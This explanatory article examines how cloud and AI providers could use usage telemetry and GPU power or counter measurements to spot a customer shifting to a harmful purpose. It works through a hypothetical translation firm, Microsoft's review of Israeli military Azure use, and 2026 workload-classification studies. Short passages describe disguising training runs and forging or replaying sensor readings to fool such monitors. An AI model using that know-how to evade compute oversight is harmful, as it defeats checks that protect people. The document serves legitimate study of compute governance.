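# Aggregate usage telemetry as an early signal that a customer's purpose has changed

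## What is usage telemetry, and what counts as a change of purpose?

Usage telemetry is the record that a cloud or AI company keeps of how much of its service each customer uses, and when, where and in what form. It does not include the files a customer stores, the programs it runs, the questions it sends to an AI model or the answers it gets back. Companies collect these records mainly to send bills, plan capacity and keep their machines running. They may also give an early sign, without anyone reading the customer's data, that a customer who signed up for one purpose has moved to another, possibly a harmful one.

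A hypothetical translation company rents storage and graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) from a cloud provider. When it signed up, it said it would translate documents. For two years it stores about 20 terabytes and uses about 1,000 GPU-hours a month. Then, within a month, its storage rises to 200 terabytes and its GPU use to 12,000 hours, roughly equivalent to 17 GPUs running day and night.

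Many innocent events would produce those figures. The company may have won a contract to subtitle a film archive, and video takes far more storage than text. It may be building a translation model from its past work, or moving its data from another cloud provider. A faulty script may be copying the same backup every night and leaving machines switched on. Harmful explanations fit just as well. The company may be transcribing intercepted telephone calls for a government that tracks dissidents, or writing fraudulent messages in thirty languages. A thief may also be using a stolen staff password to mine cryptocurrency.

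### What providers record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts the data that computing providers hold into five groups, based on privacy policies and conversations with companies. Providers already collect customer details (names, cards, internet addresses), billing data (which hardware, for how many hours) and measurements of whole clusters of machines, such as power and network traffic. Some also measure how busy each chip is. By design, providers typically cannot inspect customers' code and data. A customer can fake its name or address far more easily than the machine-hours on its bill.

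*Metrics and dimensions*, a reference page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists counts of bytes uploaded to and downloaded from storage, requests to list files, and errors. AWS also reports the total size and number of stored objects. Companies sell access to AI models through an API, which a customer's software uses to send requests. They count tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

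| Service | Measure | What the record holds | A question it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Chip-hours | Number of chips times hours of use | How much work could the customer have done at most? |
| Computing | Chip type | Model of chip, and how many the provider linked together | Does the hardware suit AI or ordinary office software? |
| Computing | Power | Electricity that a machine or cluster draws | Are the chips busy or idle? |
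| Computing | Network traffic | Data moving between machines, and in and out of the data centre | Are many machines sharing one job? |
| Storage | Volume and growth | Bytes and number of files over time | Is this text, or something bulkier? |
| Storage | Region | Location of the data centre | Has the data moved to another country? |
| Storage | Read and write rates | Uploads, downloads and listing requests | Is this a dormant archive or material in daily use? |
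| API | Request counts and timing | Calls per minute, hour or day | Do people send these requests, or a program that never sleeps? |
| API | Token counts | Length of what goes in and comes out | Short questions or long documents? |
| API | Model chosen | Name and version of the model | Has the customer moved to a more capable or specialised one? |
| API | Error rates | Failed or refused requests | Is the software faulty, or is someone testing limits? |
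| API | Accounts and payment | Keys, users, sign-in addresses, cards | Are these the same people as before? |

The records can be detailed and up to date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives customers their own token counts by the minute through its *Usage and Cost API*, usually within five minutes of a request. The counts are divided by access key, model, region and speed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers similar counts of tokens and requests. It is less certain how long providers keep the records. Google Cloud keeps most types for up to 180 days, and some for more than a year when it needs them to combat fraud and abuse. A provider that had deleted last year's figures could not check whether the translation company is always busy in March.

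### What each kind of provider can see

A company that rents out raw machines knows the least about its customers' work. *Workload Intelligence* (Huang, Parayil and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as "largely opaque" to the cloud platform. The customer typically specifies only the type of virtual machine (a share of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one) and perhaps that the provider may interrupt it. But the provider can still measure a good deal for itself, and the six commercial providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed often gather detailed measurements of clusters and machines to tune their services. A provider could see that the translation company's chips are busy all night without learning what they are processing.

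Managed platforms supply ready-made services, such as databases, speech transcription and tools for building models. The operator knows which services a customer has switched on, so even a bill for speech transcription shows the kind of work being done. Google Cloud's "Service Data" includes settings and configurations, along with billing and technical details of use. Google Cloud runs algorithms over this data to find patterns, for purposes that include detecting fraud and abuse.

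A company that sells model access sees the time and length of every request and which model it calls. The prompts also pass through the machines that run the model, whether or not anyone keeps them. Which firm is responsible for that data depends on how the customer bought access. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data for customers who use Claude directly or through Microsoft's Foundry platform, Amazon processes it for customers of its Bedrock service, and Google processes it for the version of Claude that Google manages. If the translation company used two of these routes, each firm might see only part of its use.

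Resellers buy capacity and sell it on, so the cloud company may see one large account where the reseller sees many buyers. Google lets authorised resellers view a customer's billing, activity and statistics, and suspend its access. A reseller might know the translation company's managers but have none of the measurements from the chips. Some model companies can get limited information about their customers' own customers. Anthropic, for example, accepts "user profiles" that describe them and contain no prompts or answers.

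All of them can be incomplete. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates monitoring through billing records and similar data as deployable now, but notes that each provider's records cover only its own machines. They miss whatever a customer runs on a rival's cloud or on the customer's own premises.

### Where telemetry ends and content begins

Providers draw this line in slightly different places in their contracts and documentation. OpenAI defines "system data" as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content, and gives usage statistics and billing information as examples. Microsoft's *Learn key privacy terms and categories of data* separates what customers supply from what Microsoft generates by running the service. It uses "telemetry" more narrowly, for data from software installed on the customer's own devices.

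Names are the most common problem. A file's size is telemetry, but a name like "intercepted calls, March" reveals what the file is about. AWS warns customers that anything they enter in tags or name fields may end up in billing or diagnostic logs. Anthropic treats the names of files attached to messages as possibly containing health information, but does not expect any in billing data or workspace names.

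Schemas, which are forms that customers can require a model's answer to fill in, raise the same difficulty. OpenAI classes them as system data, while Anthropic tells healthcare customers to keep patient information out of them because schemas lack the protection that prompts receive. A schema with fields for "caller", "location" and "political affiliation" would reveal a lot about what the translation company was doing, but it counts as telemetry under OpenAI's definition.

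Automatic labels are harder to classify as usage telemetry or content. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, for example by labeling a prompt "possible fraud". The label repeats none of the customer's words, but software had to read them to produce it. OpenAI says its abuse-monitoring logs may include such outputs, and calls them metadata derived from content. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, which means it does not normally store their prompts or answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a system in which software examines a customer's prompts across many interactions, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

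One way to decide whether a record is telemetry or content is to ask whether it depends on what the text means. A token count depends only on how the text divides into pieces, and would be much the same for a love letter and a ransom note of equal length. A fraud label depends on meaning, so it belongs with content when the question is how much telemetry can reveal on its own. A provider that catches an abuser with the help of such labels has not shown that usage figures would have been enough.

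### Four situations behind one jump

A change of purpose is a move from the use a customer declared, or the use the provider accepted them for, to a materially different one. This definition needs a starting point, and a description such as "translation" is a loose one. It probably covers subtitling films but probably not running a transcription service for the police. As part of a wider proposal for record-keeping and identity checks, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers of large-scale computing ask customers to declare what they will run, then automatically check the declaration against the measurements. A change of purpose need not be harmful. For example, a translation company could switch entirely to weather forecasting without hurting anyone.

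When an honest customer changes its purpose, the change is fairly easy to trace. The same staff sign in from the same places and pay with the same card, and only the amount or form of use changes. If the provider asks, the company can produce a contract. The new work may still break the provider's rules, but a conversation often settles the matter.

A customer that hid its purpose from the start may show no change in usage. If the translation company has been transcribing intercepted calls since its first day, comparing its usage with its own past reveals nothing odd. The provider would have to compare it with other translation companies, or with what it said it would do. Even a sudden jump in such a customer's usage reflects an expansion of its original purpose rather than a change of purpose.

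When an account is stolen, someone else is using the service and the customer's purpose has not changed. Unfamiliar sign-in addresses and new access keys are more useful signs of theft than volume, although Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The translation company would be the victim and would need a warning. Simply closing its account would add to the damage.

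A resold account has a genuine owner who charges other people to use it, perhaps against the provider's terms. Usage grows and becomes more mixed, with activity at all hours and several unrelated kinds of work under one name. The owner's identity papers and payment card remain valid, so checks on them reveal nothing wrong. An authorised reseller's account shows much the same pattern, so the pattern alone cannot establish a breach.

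### From changed usage to harmful purpose

An alert about the translation company is evidence, at most, that its usage changed. Concluding that the kind of work changed requires separate evidence, and so does concluding that the purpose became harmful.

To establish that a customer's usage has changed, the provider needs a baseline of the usage it expects from that customer, and it has to rule out changes in its own metering or prices. It should also find out whether the customer has moved over work it used to do elsewhere, which would increase its usage with this provider without changing its total usage.

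To tell whether a customer's kind of work has changed, the provider needs measurements that differ between kinds of work. AI work divides mainly into training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data, and inference, which runs the finished model to get answers. Total chip-hours do not separate the two because, as Heim and colleagues point out, a customer can use the same allotment of chips for one long training run, several short ones or inference. Power use alone is also insufficient, since Ansari notes that it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Patterns such as how steadily the chips work and how the machines exchange data help more.

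Totals can at least exclude some explanations. An upper limit on the calculations a customer performed is

operations ≤ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second.

A modern AI chip peaks at around 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the company's 12,000 chip-hours allow at most about 4.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is over 200 times as many. The company therefore did not train such a model on this provider's machines that month. It did have ample capacity for transcription. If one chip can transcribe fifty hours of speech in an hour, 12,000 chip-hours are enough for 600,000 hours of recordings.

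The storage figures are just as ambiguous. The extra 180 terabytes could hold about 90,000 hours of film at two gigabytes an hour, or about six million hours of calls at ordinary telephone quality. A record of file sizes, or of reads and writes, might help distinguish between the two. If it does, and the provider also sees a speech transcription service on the bill, the provider has good reason to think that a company which used to translate documents is now processing recorded speech.

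The provider still does not know whose speech the customer is processing. Subtitling an archive of old interviews and transcribing a wiretap can use the same model, the same chips and similar files. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot currently verify details such as the type of data used for a model without direct access to the customer's code and data. Evidence about purpose has to come from other sources: the contract with the film archive, the identity of the final client, files that the company agrees to show, a court order or a journalist's report. Someone must then judge whether the use breaks the law or the provider's rules, because measurements cannot settle that.

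A customer's use can also become harmful without either of the earlier changes. If the company switched from translating holiday brochures to translating the same number of fraudulent letters, of the same length and at the same hours, its telemetry could stay the same.

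## What did usage records reveal in Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer?

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to Israel's Ministry of Defense, after journalists reported that a military intelligence unit was using them to store and analyse Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated the report without opening the customer's files, so it faced much the same problem as the translation company's provider, though with a far larger customer.

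### The growth on record

In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported the first figures, drawn from leaked commercial records from Israel's defense ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The military's monthly use of AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose sevenfold in October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began. By March 2024 it was 64 times the pre-war level. In the first year of the war, translation made up about half of the military's AI use in an average month, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model about a quarter. The military also bought speech-to-text and document analysis.

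A month later the Associated Press (AP) published its own investigation, based partly on internal Microsoft data. In *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported that the military's AI use in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the attack. The military's stored data had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. Its use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

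Both investigations describe AI use in March 2024, so the gap between the 64-fold and 200-fold increases must come from the starting level or from what each counted. When the starting level is small, a slight difference in it changes the multiple a lot, and the military had begun buying GPT-4 only in August 2023. The storage figures vary too. +972 Magazine found that average storage use was 60 percent higher in the first six months of the war than in the four months before it. TechCentral.ie's *Leaked documents reveal close ties between Microsoft and Israeli military* (2025) reported a rise of more than 155 percent between June 2023 and April 2024, citing documents obtained by the news site Drop Site. Any of these increases would probably have triggered an automatic alert, but the estimated size of the change would have depended heavily on the monitor's baseline.

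The leaked records did not show how army units used the tools. About a third of the purchases were for systems isolated from the internet, which +972 Magazine took as a sign of combat or intelligence work rather than office administration. An Israeli intelligence officer gave more direct evidence, telling AP that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance.

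### From the first review to the suspension

Microsoft (2025) responded in May with a statement about an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm. Microsoft said that, after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. The statement did not mention usage data. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

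The review cleared the customer even though the growth in usage had been public for months. More specific allegations followed on 6 August 2025, when The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls onto Azure. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. The leaked documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data was on servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel.

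On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review, directed by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. Microsoft said the new report contained "additional and precise allegations", and that the company's standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified subscriptions and services for a unit within the ministry. The review was still under way.

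### What Microsoft examined

Smith wrote that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. They found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's storage consumption in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

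The evidence about storage and AI is the kind that usage telemetry contains, but Microsoft has not disclosed which records it came from or how much weight the reviewers gave to each. A financial statement could show what the ministry paid for storage. An email could show what a customer's officer told a Microsoft engineer about the files, which is much closer to evidence of purpose. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's local executives knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". If the review found messages showing that they knew this, those messages may have mattered more than any usage figure.

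Smith also acknowledged that The Guardian had helped the review by drawing on sources outside Microsoft, whose information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft therefore based the suspension on usage figures, internal correspondence and journalism.

Press accounts sometimes claimed more than Microsoft did. The AP story that SecurityWeek published as *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* said the review had found that customers were using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. In his memo, Smith confirmed only "elements" of the reporting and did not list them.

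### What 11,500 terabytes could hold

Ordinary digital telephone audio takes 64 kilobits a second, or 28.8 megabytes an hour. At that rate the data in the Netherlands would amount to

11,500 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 28.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> bytes per hour ≈ 400 million hours.

+972 Magazine equated the volume of data to roughly 200 million hours, which implies a bit rate of about 128 kilobits a second. The same volume could hold very different kinds of data.

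| Possible content | Assumed size | Amount in 11,500 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Phone audio at 64 kilobits a second | 28.8 megabytes an hour | About 400 million hours |
| Phone audio at 128 kilobits a second | 57.6 megabytes an hour | About 200 million hours |
| Video, such as drone footage | 2 gigabytes an hour | About 5.8 million hours |
| Aerial or satellite images | 1 gigabyte each | 11.5 million images |
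| Backups of office systems | 10 terabytes a copy | 1,150 copies |

An army has plausible reasons to keep all of these, and the stored data may have been a mixture of them. Dozens of Israeli units bought services from Azure, and the leaked documents did not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

Volume is more useful for checking a specific allegation. Israeli sources described the project's goal as storing "a million calls an hour". If calls last two minutes on average, a million calls contain about 33,000 hours of audio. Recording at that pace around the clock would add about 23 terabytes a day and fill 11,500 terabytes in roughly 500 days. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), citing The Guardian, dates the start of the system to 2022, so there was enough time. The volume is therefore consistent with the allegation, though a goal is not a measured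 rate and the length of the calls is a guess. If the Dutch servers had held only 50 terabytes, the claim that they contained a huge archive of calls would have been hard to believe.

### What a monitor could have concluded

If Microsoft had run an automatic monitor on the ministry's billing and usage records, with no access to content, emails or press reports, it would almost certainly have raised an alert in October 2023, when AI use rose sevenfold in a month. That alert would have come 22 months before the August 2025 report.

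Anyone reading the alert would also have known that a war had started, and a military at war translates more documents, stores more footage and runs more software of every kind. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the head of the army's computing unit, said in a lecture reported by +972 Magazine that the army turned to commercial clouds because its own systems had run out of resources after the ground invasion. Microsoft also gave the Israeli government limited emergency support for hostage rescue in those weeks. These explanations could account for much of the jump without any mass surveillance.

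The jump may also have come too late to mark the start of the alleged surveillance. If Unit 8200 was already storing calls in 2022, a baseline from the summer of 2023 would have included them. Growth in storage also might not have surprised the people managing the account. According to +972 Magazine, internal Microsoft documents from 2023 noted that the unit's leaders hoped to multiply their data "tenfold" over the next few years, and forecast hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue over five years. If an analyst had asked the sales team about the growth, they could have been told it was planned.

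Comparing usage with the declared purpose might have been more productive. Microsoft told +972 Magazine that its engagement with Unit 8200 was based on strengthening cybersecurity. Security work can generate very large logs, but it doesn't obviously require speech-to-text. SecurityWeek reported that internal Microsoft data linked several subscriptions to Unit 8200. If those subscriptions combined growing storage in the Netherlands with heavy transcription and translation, Microsoft had good reason to ask a signals intelligence unit what it was transcribing. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the published figures mostly cover the whole military, but Microsoft could have checked.

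From the records alone, a monitor could have established that usage had changed. The monitor might also have found that some units were processing a lot of speech and foreign-language text, but the published breakdown covers only wartime, so it does not show whether the kind of work had changed. The monitor could not have determined whose speech it was, or whether the military had collected it through mass surveillance. The records would have justified questions from late 2023 onwards, but probably not a suspension.

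The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) argues that the first review cleared Microsoft "partly because those who knew most told the least". It reports that some Israel-based staff appeared to understand the military purpose of the data, and that senior executives faced the possibility that these staff had concealed it. If they had, an alert sent to the local account team for an explanation might have gone no further.

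Another possible signal came after the story broke. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, citing screenshots from whistleblowers. The council alleges that the ministry began a bulk transfer of surveillance files out of Europe on 7 August, after Microsoft had raised the quotas that limit how fast data can move in and out of storage. Microsoft opened its review eight days later. Moving all 11,500 terabytes in eight days would take a steady 133 gigabits a second, which should be easy to see in traffic records. The council contends that Microsoft effectively hindered its own investigation. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that the transfer was the customer's choice and that it "in no way impeded" the investigation.

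A request for more quota is a good time to check what a customer is doing, because the provider already has to decide whether to allow the increase. A sudden data transfer a day after damaging press coverage is more suspicious than wartime growth in usage, although a customer might also move its data just because it feared a suspension.

### How the review ended

Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Neither Microsoft nor its outside advisers had looked at the ministry's content. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the summary does not include the ministry's response.

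The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported the company's plans for tighter controls. The summary lists five areas of work:

- stronger reviews before Microsoft signs national security contracts
- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its use policies and how it applies them
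- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
- a new channel, open to anonymous reports, for employees' concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys technology

None of the new controls commits Microsoft to monitoring changes in a customer's usage. The closest are the periodic reviews, which are meant to consider an "evolving scope of work or intervening events". Microsoft also says it will re-examine what triggers extra checks on a customer. A doubling of storage could be such a trigger, but the summary does not mention storage, AI consumption or any numerical threshold. The new controls rely mainly on people noticing and reporting problems. That is a reasonable response to a case in which employees may have known more than headquarters did, but it leaves the role of usage records largely unchanged.

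The Decoder points out that the summary also leaves out the departures of Microsoft Israel's general manager, Alon Haimovich, and several other managers. The Israeli newspaper Globes had linked the departures to an inquiry into whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

Israeli officials have disputed both the allegation and the effect of the suspension. The military told +972 Magazine that it works with companies under legally supervised agreements and in accordance with international law, and later denied that Microsoft was helping or had helped it store or process data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding about storage in the Netherlands, unless the military meant that Microsoft's staff did not handle the data. The military had earlier told AP that AI tools made its intelligence more accurate and had often reduced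 civilian casualties. An anonymous Israeli security official said the suspension would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces.

Critics mostly welcomed the suspension but called it too narrow. Hossam Nasr of No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, said the company had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit". Amnesty International (2025) wanted Microsoft to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. A joint letter described in Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) made a similar demand and asked Microsoft to end relationships that contribute to abuses. In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined others in asking for the full findings. After the Israeli manager's departure, it said those demands remained urgent.

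Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025), questioned whether cloud providers should be responsible for monitoring customers' use at all, and under which country's laws. Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the military from shifting the same work to its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's usage records would show a matching rise in storage and transcription on those subscriptions. Microsoft has since said that the customer moved the data to another provider, which Microsoft's records do not cover.

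## What can hardware measurements reveal about the work being run?

The Israeli ministry bought services with names such as translation and speech-to-text, so Microsoft could tell from the bills what kind of work the ministry was doing. The bill for a customer that rents bare GPUs doesn't list such names. The provider can still try to infer the kind of computation from measurements of the machines, such as a chip's power draw and memory use. Researchers call this workload classification. During 2026 several groups tested it on AI work, mainly to help governments check whether someone is training a large model, which some laws treat differently from running one. A cloud provider could use the same methods to check whether the translation company has started a different kind of work.

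### From sensor readings to a label

To check whether a rented GPU is training a model or running a finished one, a provider would usually follow five steps.

1. Sample the signals. Software reads the chip's sensors at a fixed interval, often once a second.
2. Cut the readings into windows, for example of 30 seconds each.
3. Compute features for each window. A feature is a number that summarises the readings, such as the average power or how much the power swings.
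4. Train a classifier on windows from known jobs, so that it learns which features go with which kind of work.
5. Test the classifier on runs that it has not seen.

The last step is easy to get wrong because two windows from the same run resemble each other whatever the work is. In *Supervised Classification of Cloud Workload Behavior Using Out-of-Band Performance Metrics*, Van Devender, Le and colleagues used measurements from earlier research, in which four ordinary data-processing jobs ran five times each on two cloud systems, and averaged them over each minute. Their classifier identified the jobs very accurately. But they split the minutes at random, 60 percent for training and 40 percent for testing, so the classifier could be trained on one minute of a run and tested on the next. Some of the accuracy may have come from recognising the run rather than the job.

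### Results for undisguised work

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine counters that Nvidia's GPUs already maintain: how busy the chip and its memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. They trained a model in 867 of the runs and ran inference in 352. The other 185 included physics simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. When they divided their data, they kept all the windows from each run together.

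A 30-second window contains 270 readings, which Rahman and Tajdari turned into 166 features, including averages, ranges and measures of whether power or memory use repeats in a regular cycle. They gave the features to a random forest, which combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees. It labelled 98.2 percent of windows correctly as training or something else. It identified 98.9 percent of the training windows and mislabelled 3.06 percent of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

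The 98.2 percent figure covers both ordinary work and 421 training runs that Rahman and Tajdari had disguised, and some disguises are much harder to detect than others. On undisguised work, the classifier made no mistakes on new runs when its training data covered all nine GPU models. When they left one undisguised workload at a time out of the training data and tested an early version of the classifier on it, average accuracy was 97.6 percent. A cloud provider should probably pay more attention to the 97.6 percent figure, since its customers will run many programs that nobody has recorded and labelled.

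The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. It scored 100 percent on eight of the nine and above 99 percent on the B200. Variety in the training data seems to matter a great deal. A classifier trained on a single consumer card often got fewer than half of the windows right on a data-centre chip. The test chips ran many of the same programs as the training chips, so the test shows that the method transfers to new chips but is weaker evidence that it transfers to new kinds of work.

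Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight GPUs, all made by Nvidia. They note that they did not test inference for many users at once or large data-processing pipelines, both of which are common in real data centres. Inference for many users is the translation company's main business.

### Why training takes about three times the computation

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights, and it processes a token by multiplying the token's numerical form by one table after another. This is called the forward pass, and inference uses only this pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the model's error. For each table, the backward pass does two multiplications, each about as large as the one in the forward pass. One calculates how the table's weights should change, and the other carries the error back to the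 previous table.

For a model with N weights, the approximate cost of each token is

inference: 2N operations

training: 2N + 4N = 6N operations.

A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token for inference and 42 billion for training. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a constraint no customer can escape. A customer can spread the energy use over time or train on less data, but cannot train on a given number of tokens with only the energy that inference on them would use.

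The threefold difference is of limited use for detection, because a provider that rents out chips does not know how many tokens they process. A GPU that trains on one million tokens does roughly as much arithmetic as one that runs inference on three million, so total energy would not distinguish them.

Rahman and Tajdari's final design relies on patterns over time. One forest classifier uses every feature to identify whether the work is AI at all. A second separates training from inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. They had also tested a simpler measure, the amount of arithmetic a job performs for each byte it moves from memory, but 101 of 286 non-training setups on an H100 chip fell inside the range typical of training.

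Some of the inference work that most closely matched training was language models processing their prompts. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, as it does in training, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. A translation company that feeds whole books into a model might therefore look more like a company training a model than a chatbot company would, even though it only runs inference.

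### Measuring electricity from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own counters. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 open-weight language models, each in inference and in three forms of training, and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data.

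The probe registers changes in current but not its steady level, so the classifier had to rely on patterns in those changes. Training was easiest to recognise at the end of each step, when the computer updates the weights. Memory speed probably limits this update, which leaves the arithmetic units less busy and produces a brief dip in power. Inference has no such update. The classifier lost little accuracy when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 readings, so a cheaper instrument might be enough. They tested only one GPU, so it is unknown whether the same classifier would work on a different chip.

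A single meter on a large data centre's power supply is much simpler to install than a probe on every chip, but it measures many jobs mixed together. When many GPUs train one model, they calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the power of the whole group rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute simulated recordings, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so billing records that add up usage by the minute or hour would not show the rhythm.

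The detector responds to any strong, regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference may produce one, and they measured another caused by a GPU's own power management. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power measurements. There are now some figures, but those for a whole building are simulated, and the only real hardware measured was a single GPU.

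### Checking the work against a declaration

A classifier trained to recognise training runs cannot detect that a customer has moved from one kind of inference to another. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method closer to what a provider would need to detect a change of purpose. He recorded the current an H200 drew while it did only the work its operator had declared, then looked for departures from those recordings. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

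Kimpson used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits data at random. A window unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits and gets a high score. The model needed no examples of forbidden work, such as training. He used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold so that 5 percent of their windows would exceed it. The alarm required three out of five consecutive windows to exceed the threshold, so that one odd window would not trigger it.

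In a day of recordings set aside for testing, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson inserted between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. Text generation accounted for less than half an hour, which is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour.

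The monitor was also in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. A conventional classifier that Kimpson trained for comparison correctly raised no alarm on the same work, because it was designed to detect training. An alarm from the monitor means only that the work is undeclared. The monitor's score did not separate training from other undeclared work, and it flagged a run that performed the training computations but discarded every update.

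Such a check depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings used to build the model, the check flagged every window of it. The same would happen to a customer who accidentally left something out of their declaration. In another test, he built the model from text generation alone but included idle time when setting the threshold. The idle windows scored so high that they raised the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so only a test with a known training job would have exposed the fault. Work also varies from day to day, and a check based on about four minutes of text generation flagged 29 percent of the windows recorded on other days.

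Every AI job in the experiment used the same small model, with 168 million weights. So the results do not show whether the check would detect the translation company replacing its translation model with a speech transcription model. It might, if the new model put a different load on the chip. But then a newer translation model could also set off the alarm, and the provider would have to ask the company which change it had made.

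### Cost, control and exposure

The available signals differ in what they cost to collect, who could tamper with them and how much they give away about the customer.

| Signal | Cost of collecting it | Who controls the sensor | What it has revealed in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in GPU counters | No measurable slowdown | Whoever runs the machine's system software | Training, inference or non-AI work |
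| Detailed profiling | Jobs take 13 to 54 times as long | Whoever runs the machine's system software | Different families of inference |
| Current probe on a GPU | A probe for each GPU, and physical access | Whoever installs the probe | Training, inference or non-AI work; departures from declared work |
| Facility power meter | One meter for many GPUs | The building's owner, a utility or an inspector | The rhythm of large training runs, in simulation |
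| Data-centre network traffic | Equipment to copy the traffic, and storage for it | Whoever runs the network | Which machines share a job; which known program is running |

According to Rahman and Tajdari, an earlier system called WAVE used a debugging tool to read detailed counters inside the GPU and told families of inference apart with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. This kind of profiling slows the work too much for any provider to run it on paying customers all the time, although a short check on a suspicious machine might be tolerable.

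Control of the sensor matters most when a regulator is checking the company that owns the machines. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who controls both the hardware and the software could forge the built-in readings or replay old ones, which is their main argument for an outside probe. A cloud provider watching a tenant is in a stronger position because, as Rahman and Tajdari describe it, the tenant controls its own programs but not the underlying system or the hardware. However, the provider may lose direct access to some of the counters if the tenant rents a whole machine and runs its own operating system on it.

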